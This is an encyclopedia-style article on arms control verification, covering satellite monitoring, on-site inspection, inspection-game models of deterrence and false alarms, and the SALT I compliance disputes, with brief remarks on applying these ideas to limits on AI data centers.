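# Verification by national technical means and by on-site inspection

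## The range from remote monitoring to on-site inspection

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test or deploy, and most include some way to check that the parties comply. A state can check from outside with its own satellites, radars, seismic stations and radio receivers, which diplomats call national technical means of verification (NTM). It can also rely on on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place inside the other state under rights set out in the agreement. Since the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have tried nearly every mixture of the two, and have also signed agreements with no checks at all. It is still an open question whether states under remote monitoring alone have behaved more like states under inspection or more like states that nobody was checking. The question has recently come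 up again over artificial intelligence, because satellites can easily photograph a data center, which is a large, hot building, but can't show what is happening inside.

### Monitoring, verification and political judgment

Monitoring is collecting information about what a state is doing, and verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, divides the process into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Treaty language comes first because analysts can't tell whether a photographed missile breaks the agreement until the parties have defined which missiles count. Analysts then sort the raw data and try to clear up ambiguities, usually with only partial success. Political leaders decide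 whether the resulting evidence amounts to a violation and whether it matters, an evaluation Woolf calls "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

One US-Soviet treaty forbade changing a missile's throw-weight, the payload it can lift, by more than 5 percent. Allan Krass, whose 1985 book opens with *Verification*, an introductory chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thought that existing instruments might detect a change of that size with only about 50 percent confidence. However much analysts improve their work, someone still has to decide how to respond to such uncertain evidence.

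### What the sensors observe

No treaty defines national technical means. The term first appeared in a treaty in 1972, in the ABM Treaty on missile defenses. Krass, in SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, found no definition in that treaty or in the later ones that rely on the term. The United States did not want to discuss its secret systems and feared that an incomplete list would leave unlisted systems without legal protection. By American accounts, the Soviet Union did not want to recognize US listening posts in third countries.

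The photographic satellite matters most. The sharpness of its images has a physical limit, because light spreads slightly when a mirror of finite width gathers it. A mirror of diameter *D* at altitude *H* cannot separate two points on the ground closer together than roughly *WH/D*, where *W* is the wavelength of the light. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* gives this limit as 4.6 centimeters for a 2.4-meter mirror at 200 kilometers. Air turbulence and small pointing errors raise the practical limit to 10–15 centimeters, which Krass, working only from open sources, took as a reasonable guess at what military satellites could do in 1985. This is ample for large weapons, since an analyst needs a resolution of about 3 meters to detect a missile site and 1.5 meters to identify its general type.

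Sharper pictures cover less ground, though. At its finest resolution such a camera photographs a patch about 800 meters wide, so operators take close-ups only when they already have some reason to look at a place. Cloud and the long winter darkness at high latitudes block the view, and the camera records nothing underground, underwater, under good camouflage or under a roof. In July 1962 Khrushchev made a related complaint to the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, whose report appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their talks. Khrushchev said his own people had shown him photographs of airfields and factories, and he could see the planes and factories but could not tell what the planes were for or what the factories made.

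Other sensors fill some of these gaps:

- **Thermal infrared.** Detectors pick up heat, at a resolution about a hundred times coarser than the best photographs. That is enough to find a working reactor or factory by its waste heat.
- **Radar.** Imaging radar works at night and through cloud, and large ground radars follow missiles during flight tests. Neither gives a view of the inside of a building.
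- **Seismic stations.** They record the shock that an underground explosion sends through rock. Small earthquakes produce similar records, and telling the two apart is harder than detecting them.
- **Signal interception.** Receivers collect telemetry, the stream of measurements that a missile transmits during a test. An outsider can estimate throw-weight from it, unless the testing state encrypts the signal, which is far easier than hiding a missile silo from a camera.

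None of these instruments can count the warheads on a missile in its silo, though Robert Perry of the Rand Corporation, in *The Faces of Verification* (1977), had no doubt that remote sensors could distinguish a missile type with multiple warheads from a similar type with one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that the negotiators of the 1970s limited launchers because counting warheads would have required the inspections that Moscow refused.

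### Five levels of verification

Agreements fall into five rough levels, according to what a state can use to check the other side.

| Level | What the checking state can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No agreed means of checking | Moscow Treaty on strategic warheads, 2002 |
| NTM alone | Its own sensors, sometimes with a promise of non-interference | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963; SALT I agreements, 1972 |
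| NTM with cooperative measures | Its own sensors, plus data or displays from the other side | SALT II Treaty, 1979 |
| Inspection of declared sites | Sensors, data and visits to facilities that the other state has reported | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 |
| Inspection with access to suspected undeclared sites | Sensors, data, routine visits and a right to seek entry elsewhere | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |

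The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. In SALT I, the first product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them. Woolf counts this as a cooperative measure, but it seems closer to NTM alone, since each state only had to refrain from interference and concealment. SALT II went further, requiring a simple exchange of weapon numbers, design differences visible from outside, and limits on withholding telemetry. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, when the Soviet delegation handed over its figures, its head remarked that this had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history".

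START, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, spans two levels. It provided for inspections of "suspect sites" but fell short of a general right to inspect anywhere. The Federation of American Scientists notes that these inspections shared an annual quota of 15 with routine data checks, and that no facility could receive more than two a year.

Agreements without verification need care as a comparison group. Under the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions, each side declared how many warheads it wished to count, the two sides had no agreed definitions, and the limit applied on a single day, December 31, 2012. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. Perry had said in 1977 that states do without verification when they trust one another, or when violations would be obvious or unimportant. If he was right, a clean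 record among such agreements is weak evidence that checking is unnecessary, because states tended to omit checks where they expected or feared cheating least.

### Types of inspection

Inspectors do several different jobs. Soon after a treaty takes effect, they carry out baseline inspections, visiting declared facilities and comparing what they find with the numbers and types reported in the first data exchange. Short-notice inspections come later and give the host little time to rearrange things. Under START, inspectors could choose a deployed missile at random and check that it carried no more warheads than the database listed, which satellites cannot do.

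Elimination inspections confirm that a state has destroyed a weapon or closed a base. In continuous monitoring, a foreign team stays at a factory gate and checks what comes out. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept one such team outside a missile assembly plant in the other's country.

All of this work tests a state's own declarations. A challenge inspection instead starts when one party suspects something and asks to inspect a place or an event, whether or not the other state ever reported anything there. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, allows for this kind of inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, the part of the treaty's protocol on inspections has 110 paragraphs, 70 of which cover the steps from the request to the conduct of the visit.

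### How inspection became the obstacle

The argument began with the first plans for nuclear disarmament. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority over atomic energy, to which the United States would give up national control in stages as the authority became able to do its job. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and then working out how to check compliance. Krass writes that the Americans were convinced that a promise without controls was an empty gesture, while the Soviets were convinced that inspection without disarmament was espionage.

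The Soviet fear had some basis. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country's aircraft could photograph all of the other's territory. Krass points out that the United States then had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces, and that its main difficulty was a shortage of accurate target data, which aerial photographs would have supplied.

The number of inspections became the issue in the talks on a nuclear test ban. In 1958, a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the conference's report as ambiguous about who would staff the posts and how to decide whether a suspicious tremor needed an inspection. Both sides stopped testing late that year while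 they negotiated. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organization CNA.

The United States usually asked for 20 inspections a year, a figure based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev again offered two or three in December 1962, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had called two to four acceptable. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

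By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven inspections. In April Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Krass reports that Washington had an undisclosed fallback of six, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy would have considered five. Some American experts thought three were enough to deter cheating.

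Krass thinks the two sides were further from agreeing on a complete test ban than a dispute over two or three visits a year suggests, and the letters support this. Moscow wanted to fix the quota first and settle the details afterwards, while the West would not fix a quota until it knew how inspections would work. Kennedy and Khrushchev had not even agreed whether inspectors could visit regions that rarely have earthquakes, where an unexplained tremor would be most suspicious.

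Khrushchev also had something to hide. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as Thompson had guessed in 1962. He may not have been hiding secret tests.

On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that American assurances about spying reminded Khrushchev of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping a man in the room, Khrushchev replied that the cat would have the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

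The same meeting cleared the way for a narrower treaty, which the three powers signed on August 5. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiators removed the need for inspections by leaving out underground tests. Underground testing then became routine. The negotiators had in effect limited the ban to tests that remote sensors could detect. This complicates any later comparison, since a treaty that relies on remote monitoring may do well partly because its negotiators covered only activities that are hard to hide.

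Moscow dropped its objections to reconnaissance satellites in the same year. Perry reports that in July Khrushchev even suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could replace inspectors in a test ban. The United States kept pressing for inspection in arms talks until 1970, when the Soviet Union flatly refused. The SALT I agreements two years later relied on NTM.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

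In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. This standard allowed for small breaches that might go undetected. Krass defended the same test, arguing that no system can be guaranteed to catch every violation.

Officials in the Reagan administration thought this standard too lax. They believed that the Soviet Union had shown it was willing to break provisions even for no military advantage, and that ignoring such breaches would hurt the United States politically. Their standard of "effective verification" therefore required detecting lesser violations as well. Woolf doubts that the change made much difference in practice. When Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he expressed high but not perfect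 confidence that the Soviet Union could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force unnoticed, which sounds much like the older standard.

Some critics rejected both standards. They argued that the United States would do nothing about a violation even if it found one, so better monitoring would not help. Others used verification as a respectable reason for opposing agreements they disliked on other grounds. Krass cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in SALT I, who said President Nixon had told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning multiple-warhead missiles. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. On its own, then, a government's claim that something is unverifiable is poor evidence of what its sensors can do.

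### What goes into a compliance record

The dispute over standards affects how to measure compliance. A treaty with a dozen trivial breaches has worked under the "adequate" standard but may have failed under the "effective" one. A compliance record therefore has to include how serious each violation was and how long it lasted, as well as how often violations occurred.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, and some tests leaked. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes how State Department officials identified Soviet "technical violations", while a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both superpowers public criticism. Counting those leaks as equal to a secret atmospheric test would make the treaty look much worse than it was.

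Detection lag, the time from the start of a violation to its discovery by another party, matters because new weapons take years to build. Perry warned that a state caught after it had partly deployed a new missile might gain as much as one that was never caught. A false alarm is the opposite error, a finding of violation against a state that was complying. Krass notes that making a monitoring system less prone to false alarms also makes it less sensitive to real violations.

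The parties may resolve a question about compliance through ordinary diplomacy or in a special forum such as the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972. If that fails, the aggrieved state can adjust its own forces or leave the treaty. It may also keep quiet, since complaining can reveal how it detected the suspected violation.

Records of treaty violations omit those that nobody discovered, and they omit more when monitoring is weak. A low count under a poorly monitored treaty could mean that the parties complied or that their sensors missed many violations. Determining which requires independent knowledge of what those sensors could detect at the time.

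## What formal models say about when remote monitoring deters cheating

The dispute over three or seven inspections a year also produced some of the first mathematics of verification. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, describes how Harold Kuhn, Michael Maschler and other game theorists took up the problem in the 1960s. They asked how a state should use a small quota of inspections, when each visit to a suspicious tremor leaves fewer visits to deter a real test later. Theorists now call such problems inspection games, in which an inspector with limited means faces a party that may break the rules and will try to hide it. These models can't establish whether a particular treaty worked, but they show what must be true for satellites alone to deter cheating, and when inspectors would add much.

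### The detection threshold

Take a state deciding whether to violate an agreement. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. If it cheats and nobody notices, it gains *G*, and if the other side catches it, it loses *L*. With a detection probability of *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. The state does better to comply whenever this is negative, which means whenever

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

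Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 1 and *L* is 3, so the threshold is 0.25. At a detection probability of 0.2, cheating is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the state cheats. At 0.3, it is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the state complies.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for an international inspectorate. It also applies this kind of reasoning to the Munich transport system, where a passenger should buy a ticket if the fine times the chance of meeting an inspector exceeds the fare. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula.

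Even a fairly low chance of detection can deter cheating. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described how American intelligence rated its own monitoring. According to O'Neill, a 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence" and a 10 to 50 percent chance as "low". With the payoffs above, the probabilities in more than half of the "low" range are high enough to deter.

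### Finding a site and knowing what it does

Detection often requires finding a site and then establishing that the work there breaks the agreement. Satellites are usually better at the first step, as Khrushchev noticed with his photographs of factories. Suppose, again for illustration, that satellites have a 0.9 chance of finding a new facility and a 0.2 chance of establishing its purpose. The probability of detection is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so the state cheats. If inspectors can enter the site and have a 0.9 chance of establishing its purpose, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the state complies.

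Multiplying the numbers assumes that the two steps are independent, so that the sites satellites find are no easier to identify than the ones they miss. This is doubtful, because a state that hides a building well will probably disguise its work too. The assumption doesn't matter in this example, because however closely the two steps are related, the chance of both finding and identifying a site is at most 0.2 with satellites alone and at least 0.8 with satellites and inspectors.

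Independence matters more when satellites make repeated observations. If each year carried an independent 0.18 chance of detection, the chance of detection within two years would be 1 − 0.82² = 0.33, which is above the threshold. But a roof that blocks the camera this year will also block it next year, so repeated passes may add almost nothing.

Inspectors, however, can't visit a facility that nobody has found. Suppose the state builds in a remote area, where satellites have only a 0.25 chance of finding the facility. Even if inspectors have a 0.9 chance of detecting the violation once the facility is found, the overall detection probability is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, which is again too low to deter the state from cheating.

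### False alarms

Real sensors also raise alarms about innocent activity, which the models described so far leave out. O'Neill objects to rating a system by its detection probability alone, because an inspecting state could then earn a perfect score by always declaring a violation, regardless of the evidence. He instead uses both the probability of an accusation when the other side has cheated and the probability of one when it hasn't.

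How much an alert means also depends on how likely a violation was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines all three numbers. Suppose that 5 percent of cases are violations, and that satellites raise an alert in 80 percent of violations and 10 percent of innocent cases. These figures are also only illustrative, and describe an activity that satellites see fairly well. The chance that an alert is real is then

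(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

Of 1,000 cases, 50 are violations and 950 are innocent. Alerts go off in 40 of the violations and 95 of the innocent cases, so only 40 of the 135 alerts come from violations.

Now suppose that inspectors visit all 135 sites, confirming 95 percent of real violations and wrongly confirming 2 percent of innocent cases. They will report 38 real violations and about 2 false ones, so about 95 percent of confirmed alerts are real violations. Where they find nothing, the chance of a violation drops to about 2 percent. This assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the satellites'. If both make the same mistake, for example because civilian equipment looks just like the banned kind, a confirmation is weaker evidence of a violation.

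Two analysts can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alert if they began with different estimates of the chance of cheating. O'Neill thinks this may explain part of the American quarrel over Soviet compliance in the 1980s. An alert that raises one analyst's estimate from 5 to 30 percent raises another's from 30 to 77. If inspectors then confirm the alert, the estimates rise to about 95 and 99 percent, and the two analysts disagree much less.

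False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may suffer for a violation it never committed has less reason to comply. In Avenhaus's version, an innocent state faces a false alarm with probability *a* and loses *F* if one occurs. This raises the threshold to (*G* + *aF*)/(*G* + *L*). If *F* is 2 and *a* is 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.3.

But better monitoring can make an alert less conclusive. O'Neill gives an example in which a system improves from catching 30 percent of violations, with 20 percent false alarms, to catching 76 percent, with 10 percent false alarms. The probability of cheating falls from 53 to 12 percent, but the chance that an alert reflects a real violation also falls, from 63 to 50 percent. The better system deters so much cheating that a larger share of its alerts are false. O'Neill directed this argument at the Reagan administration, which had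 asked for verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. He thought governments should care about deterring violations and avoiding false accusations, and that how reassured they felt was a poor measure of either.

O'Neill also considers adding inspection to remote sensing. Suppose a seismic network flags a possible nuclear test, and the treaty then lets the inspecting state drill at the spot to check for radioactivity. False alarms almost disappear, although the drillers may miss some real explosions. The inspecting state can wait for stronger evidence before making an accusation, and the inspected state knows this. In one of O'Neill's examples, improving the system in this way cuts false accusations from 24 to 10 percent but raises cheating slightly, from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. Both sides still prefer the improved system.

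### Whether the inspector will follow through

The simple threshold leaves out the inspecting state's choices. Once that state is confident that the other side complies, inspections bring it only expense and false alarms, so it is tempted to stop. The other side is then tempted to cheat. Avenhaus shows that with false alarms, guaranteed compliance is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one side would gain by changing its strategy alone. In equilibrium, both sides act partly at random, and the inspected state sometimes cheats even if monitoring is good enough to pass the threshold.

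In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) finds that the better the verification technology, the less often the inspecting state will use it. One reason may be that more reliable inspections reach the threshold chance of detection with fewer visits. If a visit catches a violator half the time, the inspector has to visit half the time to reach a threshold of 0.25, but if a visit never fails, one time in four is enough. A state may therefore inspect rarely because its inspections are very good.

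Steven Brams and Morton Davis published another early analysis in 1987, which O'Neill's survey groups with models that reduce all the evidence to one indicator, reading either "innocent" or "guilty". *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) compares two versions of the game. If both sides choose at the same time, no equilibrium guarantees compliance. But if the inspecting side announces its strategy first and credibly commits to it, it can deter cheating with certainty as long as its detection probability is high enough, and both sides generally benefit.

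*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this kind of "leadership" as one of the main ideas in the field. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) applies it to a limited number of inspections. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party complies for as long as inspections remain. This suggests that the size of a quota matters, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both assumed, because deterrence may end once the inspections are used up.

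O'Neill is skeptical about some of these commitments. In Maschler's models, the inspecting state must announce in advance how much evidence will trigger an accusation, and must sometimes accuse a state it believes is innocent. Nothing would force it to keep such a promise. A treaty can more easily commit a government to a schedule of visits than to a response. Satellites have some advantage here because states fly them for military reasons and will keep using them whether or not a treaty requires it.

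Remote monitoring may also be harder to evade by careful timing. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) distinguish surveillance that the inspected party can't observe from visits that it can observe and then adjust its plans to. Ticket inspectors in Munich had this problem because regular fare dodgers recognized them before they could check anyone. But a state can calculate when many satellites will pass overhead, so remote monitoring is only partly unobservable.

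### The trade-off between transparency and security

In most of these games, the inspecting party decides whether to inspect, but between rival states the inspected side has to grant access. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control, because the access that reveals whether a state is complying can also expose its military weaknesses.

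In their model one state may arm and the other watches. Arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in each round, at which point everyone knows about it. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other side still detects it with probability τ. The two states can instead make a deal, in which the first holds back and the second rewards it out of what they both save by avoiding an arms race or a war. Call that saving *S*. A deal that relies on the watching state's own satellites and spies, which Coe and Vaynman call a "closed" deal, is possible if

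δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*B* − *k*,

where δ discounts the future and *B* is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one facing punishment. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. This resembles the simple threshold, but the penalty now has a limit. The watching state can only take back what the deal was worth, so a deal that saves little is hard to enforce.

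An "open" deal adds inspectors, data or other cooperation, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if this access revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, by adding access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. In practice, inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. Suppose a deal needs a detection probability of at least 0.25. If the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a probability of up to 0.5, a deal is possible. If it can safely allow only enough for 0.2, there is no deal, and both states arm even though they would rather not.

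The room for agreement depends on what the treaty limits and what else is near the sites to be inspected. A ban on producing fissile material would require visits to a few large, slow plants. A ban on turning that material into weapons would require visits to many military bases, where the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing. Inspectors would therefore need more access under the second ban to places where a state keeps other secrets.

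Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of rivals. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so even without inspection the British Admiralty saw "no real doubt as to the facts". Civilian aircraft factories and trained conscripts were harder to judge, since governments could quickly turn both to military use. France wanted inspectors for any limits on these forces. Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how few war supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

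Cold War negotiations over a freeze on weapons failed in 1964, while the similar SALT I talks succeeded eight years later, after satellites had improved. In the INF talks, satellites couldn't reliably follow small missiles on mobile launchers, so some inspection was necessary. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and industrial processes. American officials later designed a narrower scheme with access to one production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

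Iraq is the failure among the cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office in charge of hiding Iraq's weapons programs also ran his personal security, and inspectors wanted access to the palaces where he lived. Almost all the obstructed visits were to places of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

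Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. This seems too confident. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that full inspection was feasible, but it searched the country after the invasion, under military occupation. It is also unclear whether a government determined to remove Saddam would have accepted a clean report.

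More generally, a refusal to accept inspectors doesn't reveal how dangerous inspection would have been. By SIPRI's count, 20 of 22 American verification proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included intrusive monitoring, and negotiators made some of them expecting the other side to refuse. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by using internal documents, such as a 1951 report in which the CIA weighed the value of inspecting the Soviet Union against the American secrets that inspectors might learn in return. Such documents are better evidence than speeches, and they suggest that the trade-off was real even where governments also exploited it.

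If the theory is right, the 1963 test ban followed a general pattern in which states sign agreements without inspectors mainly where they already trust their own sensors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the same trade-off to limits on AI.

### Inspections with little chance of finding anything

Inspections can also do harm if they are too weak. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, describes "feel-good verification", in which inspectors have almost no chance of finding a violation but their presence persuades people that the problem is solved. The inspecting government then neglects other tools that might reduce the threat, and the other side has more reason to cheat because it knows how little the inspectors can see. In terms of the threshold, the inspecting government might believe that the detection probability is 0.8 when the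 other side knows it is 0.1.

The article considers inspection critical where satellites are unlikely to detect a violation, but stresses that inspectors see only the places they visit, and only while they are there. Remote collection has to cover everywhere else.

One reply is that verification is not only for catching violators. Chayes (2021), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, writes that would-be violators need to be deterred and complying states need to be reassured, and that Cold War verification did some of both. An inspection that finds nothing can still reassure complying states. In the illustrative calculation above, it cut the estimated chance of a violation from 30 percent to 2 percent.

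A state may want inspectors for the same reason. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) model a weak state that can either open its facilities to inspection or let a stronger enemy judge it on unreliable intelligence and perhaps attack. They find that better technology for disrupting that intelligence leaves the weak state worse off, and so makes it more likely to allow inspections.

This reply works only if inspectors would have had a fair chance of finding a violation. If they would report a clean site whether or not the state was cheating, their report is not evidence of compliance, and the inspection would not deter a state that knows this.

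### The missing numbers

None of these models supplies the real values of *G*, *L* or the probabilities. Seismologists can estimate error rates from recorded earthquakes and explosions, but O'Neill notes that the states that set off those explosions weren't trying to hide them. For most other activities, the probabilities rest partly on analysts' judgment. The payoffs are even harder to estimate because they depend on what another country's leaders value. O'Neill lets the inspecting state be unsure how badly the other side wants to cheat, and Weissenberger's *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991) also allows for uncertainty about the other side's payoffs, but someone still has to choose the range of possibilities.

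The size of *L* may be the most disputed value in the model. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, agrees with earlier critics that Washington rarely acts on violations, and adds that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a cheater could lose little by being caught. With *G* still at 1, lowering *L* from 3 to 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.83, so even the inspectors in the earlier example, with a detection probability of 0.81, would fail to deter cheating. If *L* is instead 9, the threshold is 0.1, and the satellites, at 0.18, would be enough on their own.

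## The record of agreements monitored only from a distance

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements on nuclear missiles that neither could check by sending inspectors. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited defenses against such missiles. These agreements, together called SALT I, left a detailed record of how two hostile states behaved when each could rely only on its own sensors and a commission in Geneva where it could complain.

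### Limits on things that satellites could count

American officials first planned to limit the missiles themselves. They switched to launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor, according to testimony by Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile specialist and US commissioner on the SCC, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Silos, unlike missiles, cannot be moved under cover.

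The Interim Agreement therefore banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gives the resulting totals as about 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Soviet Union could also have 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launch tubes, but for every tube above 740 it had to dismantle an older launcher. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides went on fitting several to each missile, so warheads multiplied while the number of launchers barely changed.

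The ABM Treaty likewise restricted launchers and large radars. It allowed each side two defended areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one, and 15 launchers at its test ranges. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, since a large radar in the interior could help guide defensive missiles. Howard Stoertz of the CIA told the senators that each installation in Moscow's missile defense was about the size of the US Capitol. The whole system, with only 64 launchers, had taken seven to nine years to build. A state that tried to defend its whole territory this way would have given its rival years of warning.

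### Promises about sensors and concealment

The Interim Agreement, as reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, limited the promises not to interfere or conceal. It protected sensors only if they operated within international law, and prohibited only "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". It also did not require the parties to change their current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

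A cover over a silo broke the rules only if the state had put it there to hide something, it hampered verification, and such covers were not already standard practice. A satellite photograph can show the cover but not why the state put it there.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Questions of this kind went to the SCC, which met in Geneva at least twice a year. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commission had no judge and could not issue orders. American intelligence agencies reported suspicious activity to an interagency group, and the president decided whether to raise it. Graybeal said Soviet replies also seemed to come from the country's leadership.

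The SCC spent its first years writing detailed rules for dismantling weapons. It took up complaints about compliance only in early 1975, at a special session the United States requested. By 1979 the United States had raised eight issues and the Soviet Union six, including one about American press leaks from the SCC. Its regulations kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, thought this made the talks franker. He said Soviet officials would tolerate the word "cheating" in a closed room but not "out in the street".

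### Disputes that began with the wording

The dispute over the SS-19 missile did the most to convince American critics that Moscow was cheating. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones but defined neither term. The United States had asked for a limit on missile volume, and the Soviet Union had refused. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation declared unilaterally that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. That was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic meters. The SS-19, which replaced it in many silos, had a volume of about 100 cubic meters.

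The two sides had agreed that silo dimensions would not grow by more than 10 to 15 percent, but this limit was itself unclear. The volume of a cylinder depends on its depth and the square of its diameter, so making a silo 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to its volume, making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent (1.15² − 1), and doing both adds 52 percent (1.15³ − 1). The American negotiator Paul Nitze told Congress in 1972 that the full increase could be made in only one dimension or in some combination of the two. SALT II later removed the doubt by capping the increase in volume at 32 percent, according to the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

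Even a clear limit on silo size would not have stopped the SS-19, which fit in a silo of the permitted dimensions. Graybeal said no one should have thought the silo rule solved the problem. But Henry Kissinger had presented the rule to Congress as a safeguard in 1972, and senators felt cheated when the larger missile appeared.

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States didn't raise it in the SCC until early 1975. Sensors contributed to the delay. Raymond McCrory of the CIA explained that analysts had needed time to work out the missile's volume. Graybeal added that officials had also been arguing about how to approach the matter. The two governments finally moved the issue to the SALT II talks, where they made the SS-19 the upper limit for light missiles, and the Soviet Union kept the missile.

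Many smaller complaints were also about definitions or procedure, and most ended with an explanation. A State Department report of July 1979, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing, describes them.

| Complaint | Source of the dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| By the US: a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, 1975 | The treaty allowed such radars at "current" test ranges but did not list the ranges | Moscow confirmed that it had two ABM test ranges, one of them Kamchatka |
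| By the US: an inaccurate report on surplus ABM test launchers | The launchers no longer worked, but Soviet crews had skipped some dismantling steps | Washington asked for accurate reports in future |
| By the USSR: 177 obsolete Atlas and Titan I launchers, some largely intact | The US had retired them before the dismantling rules existed | Washington described their condition, and SALT II exempted them |
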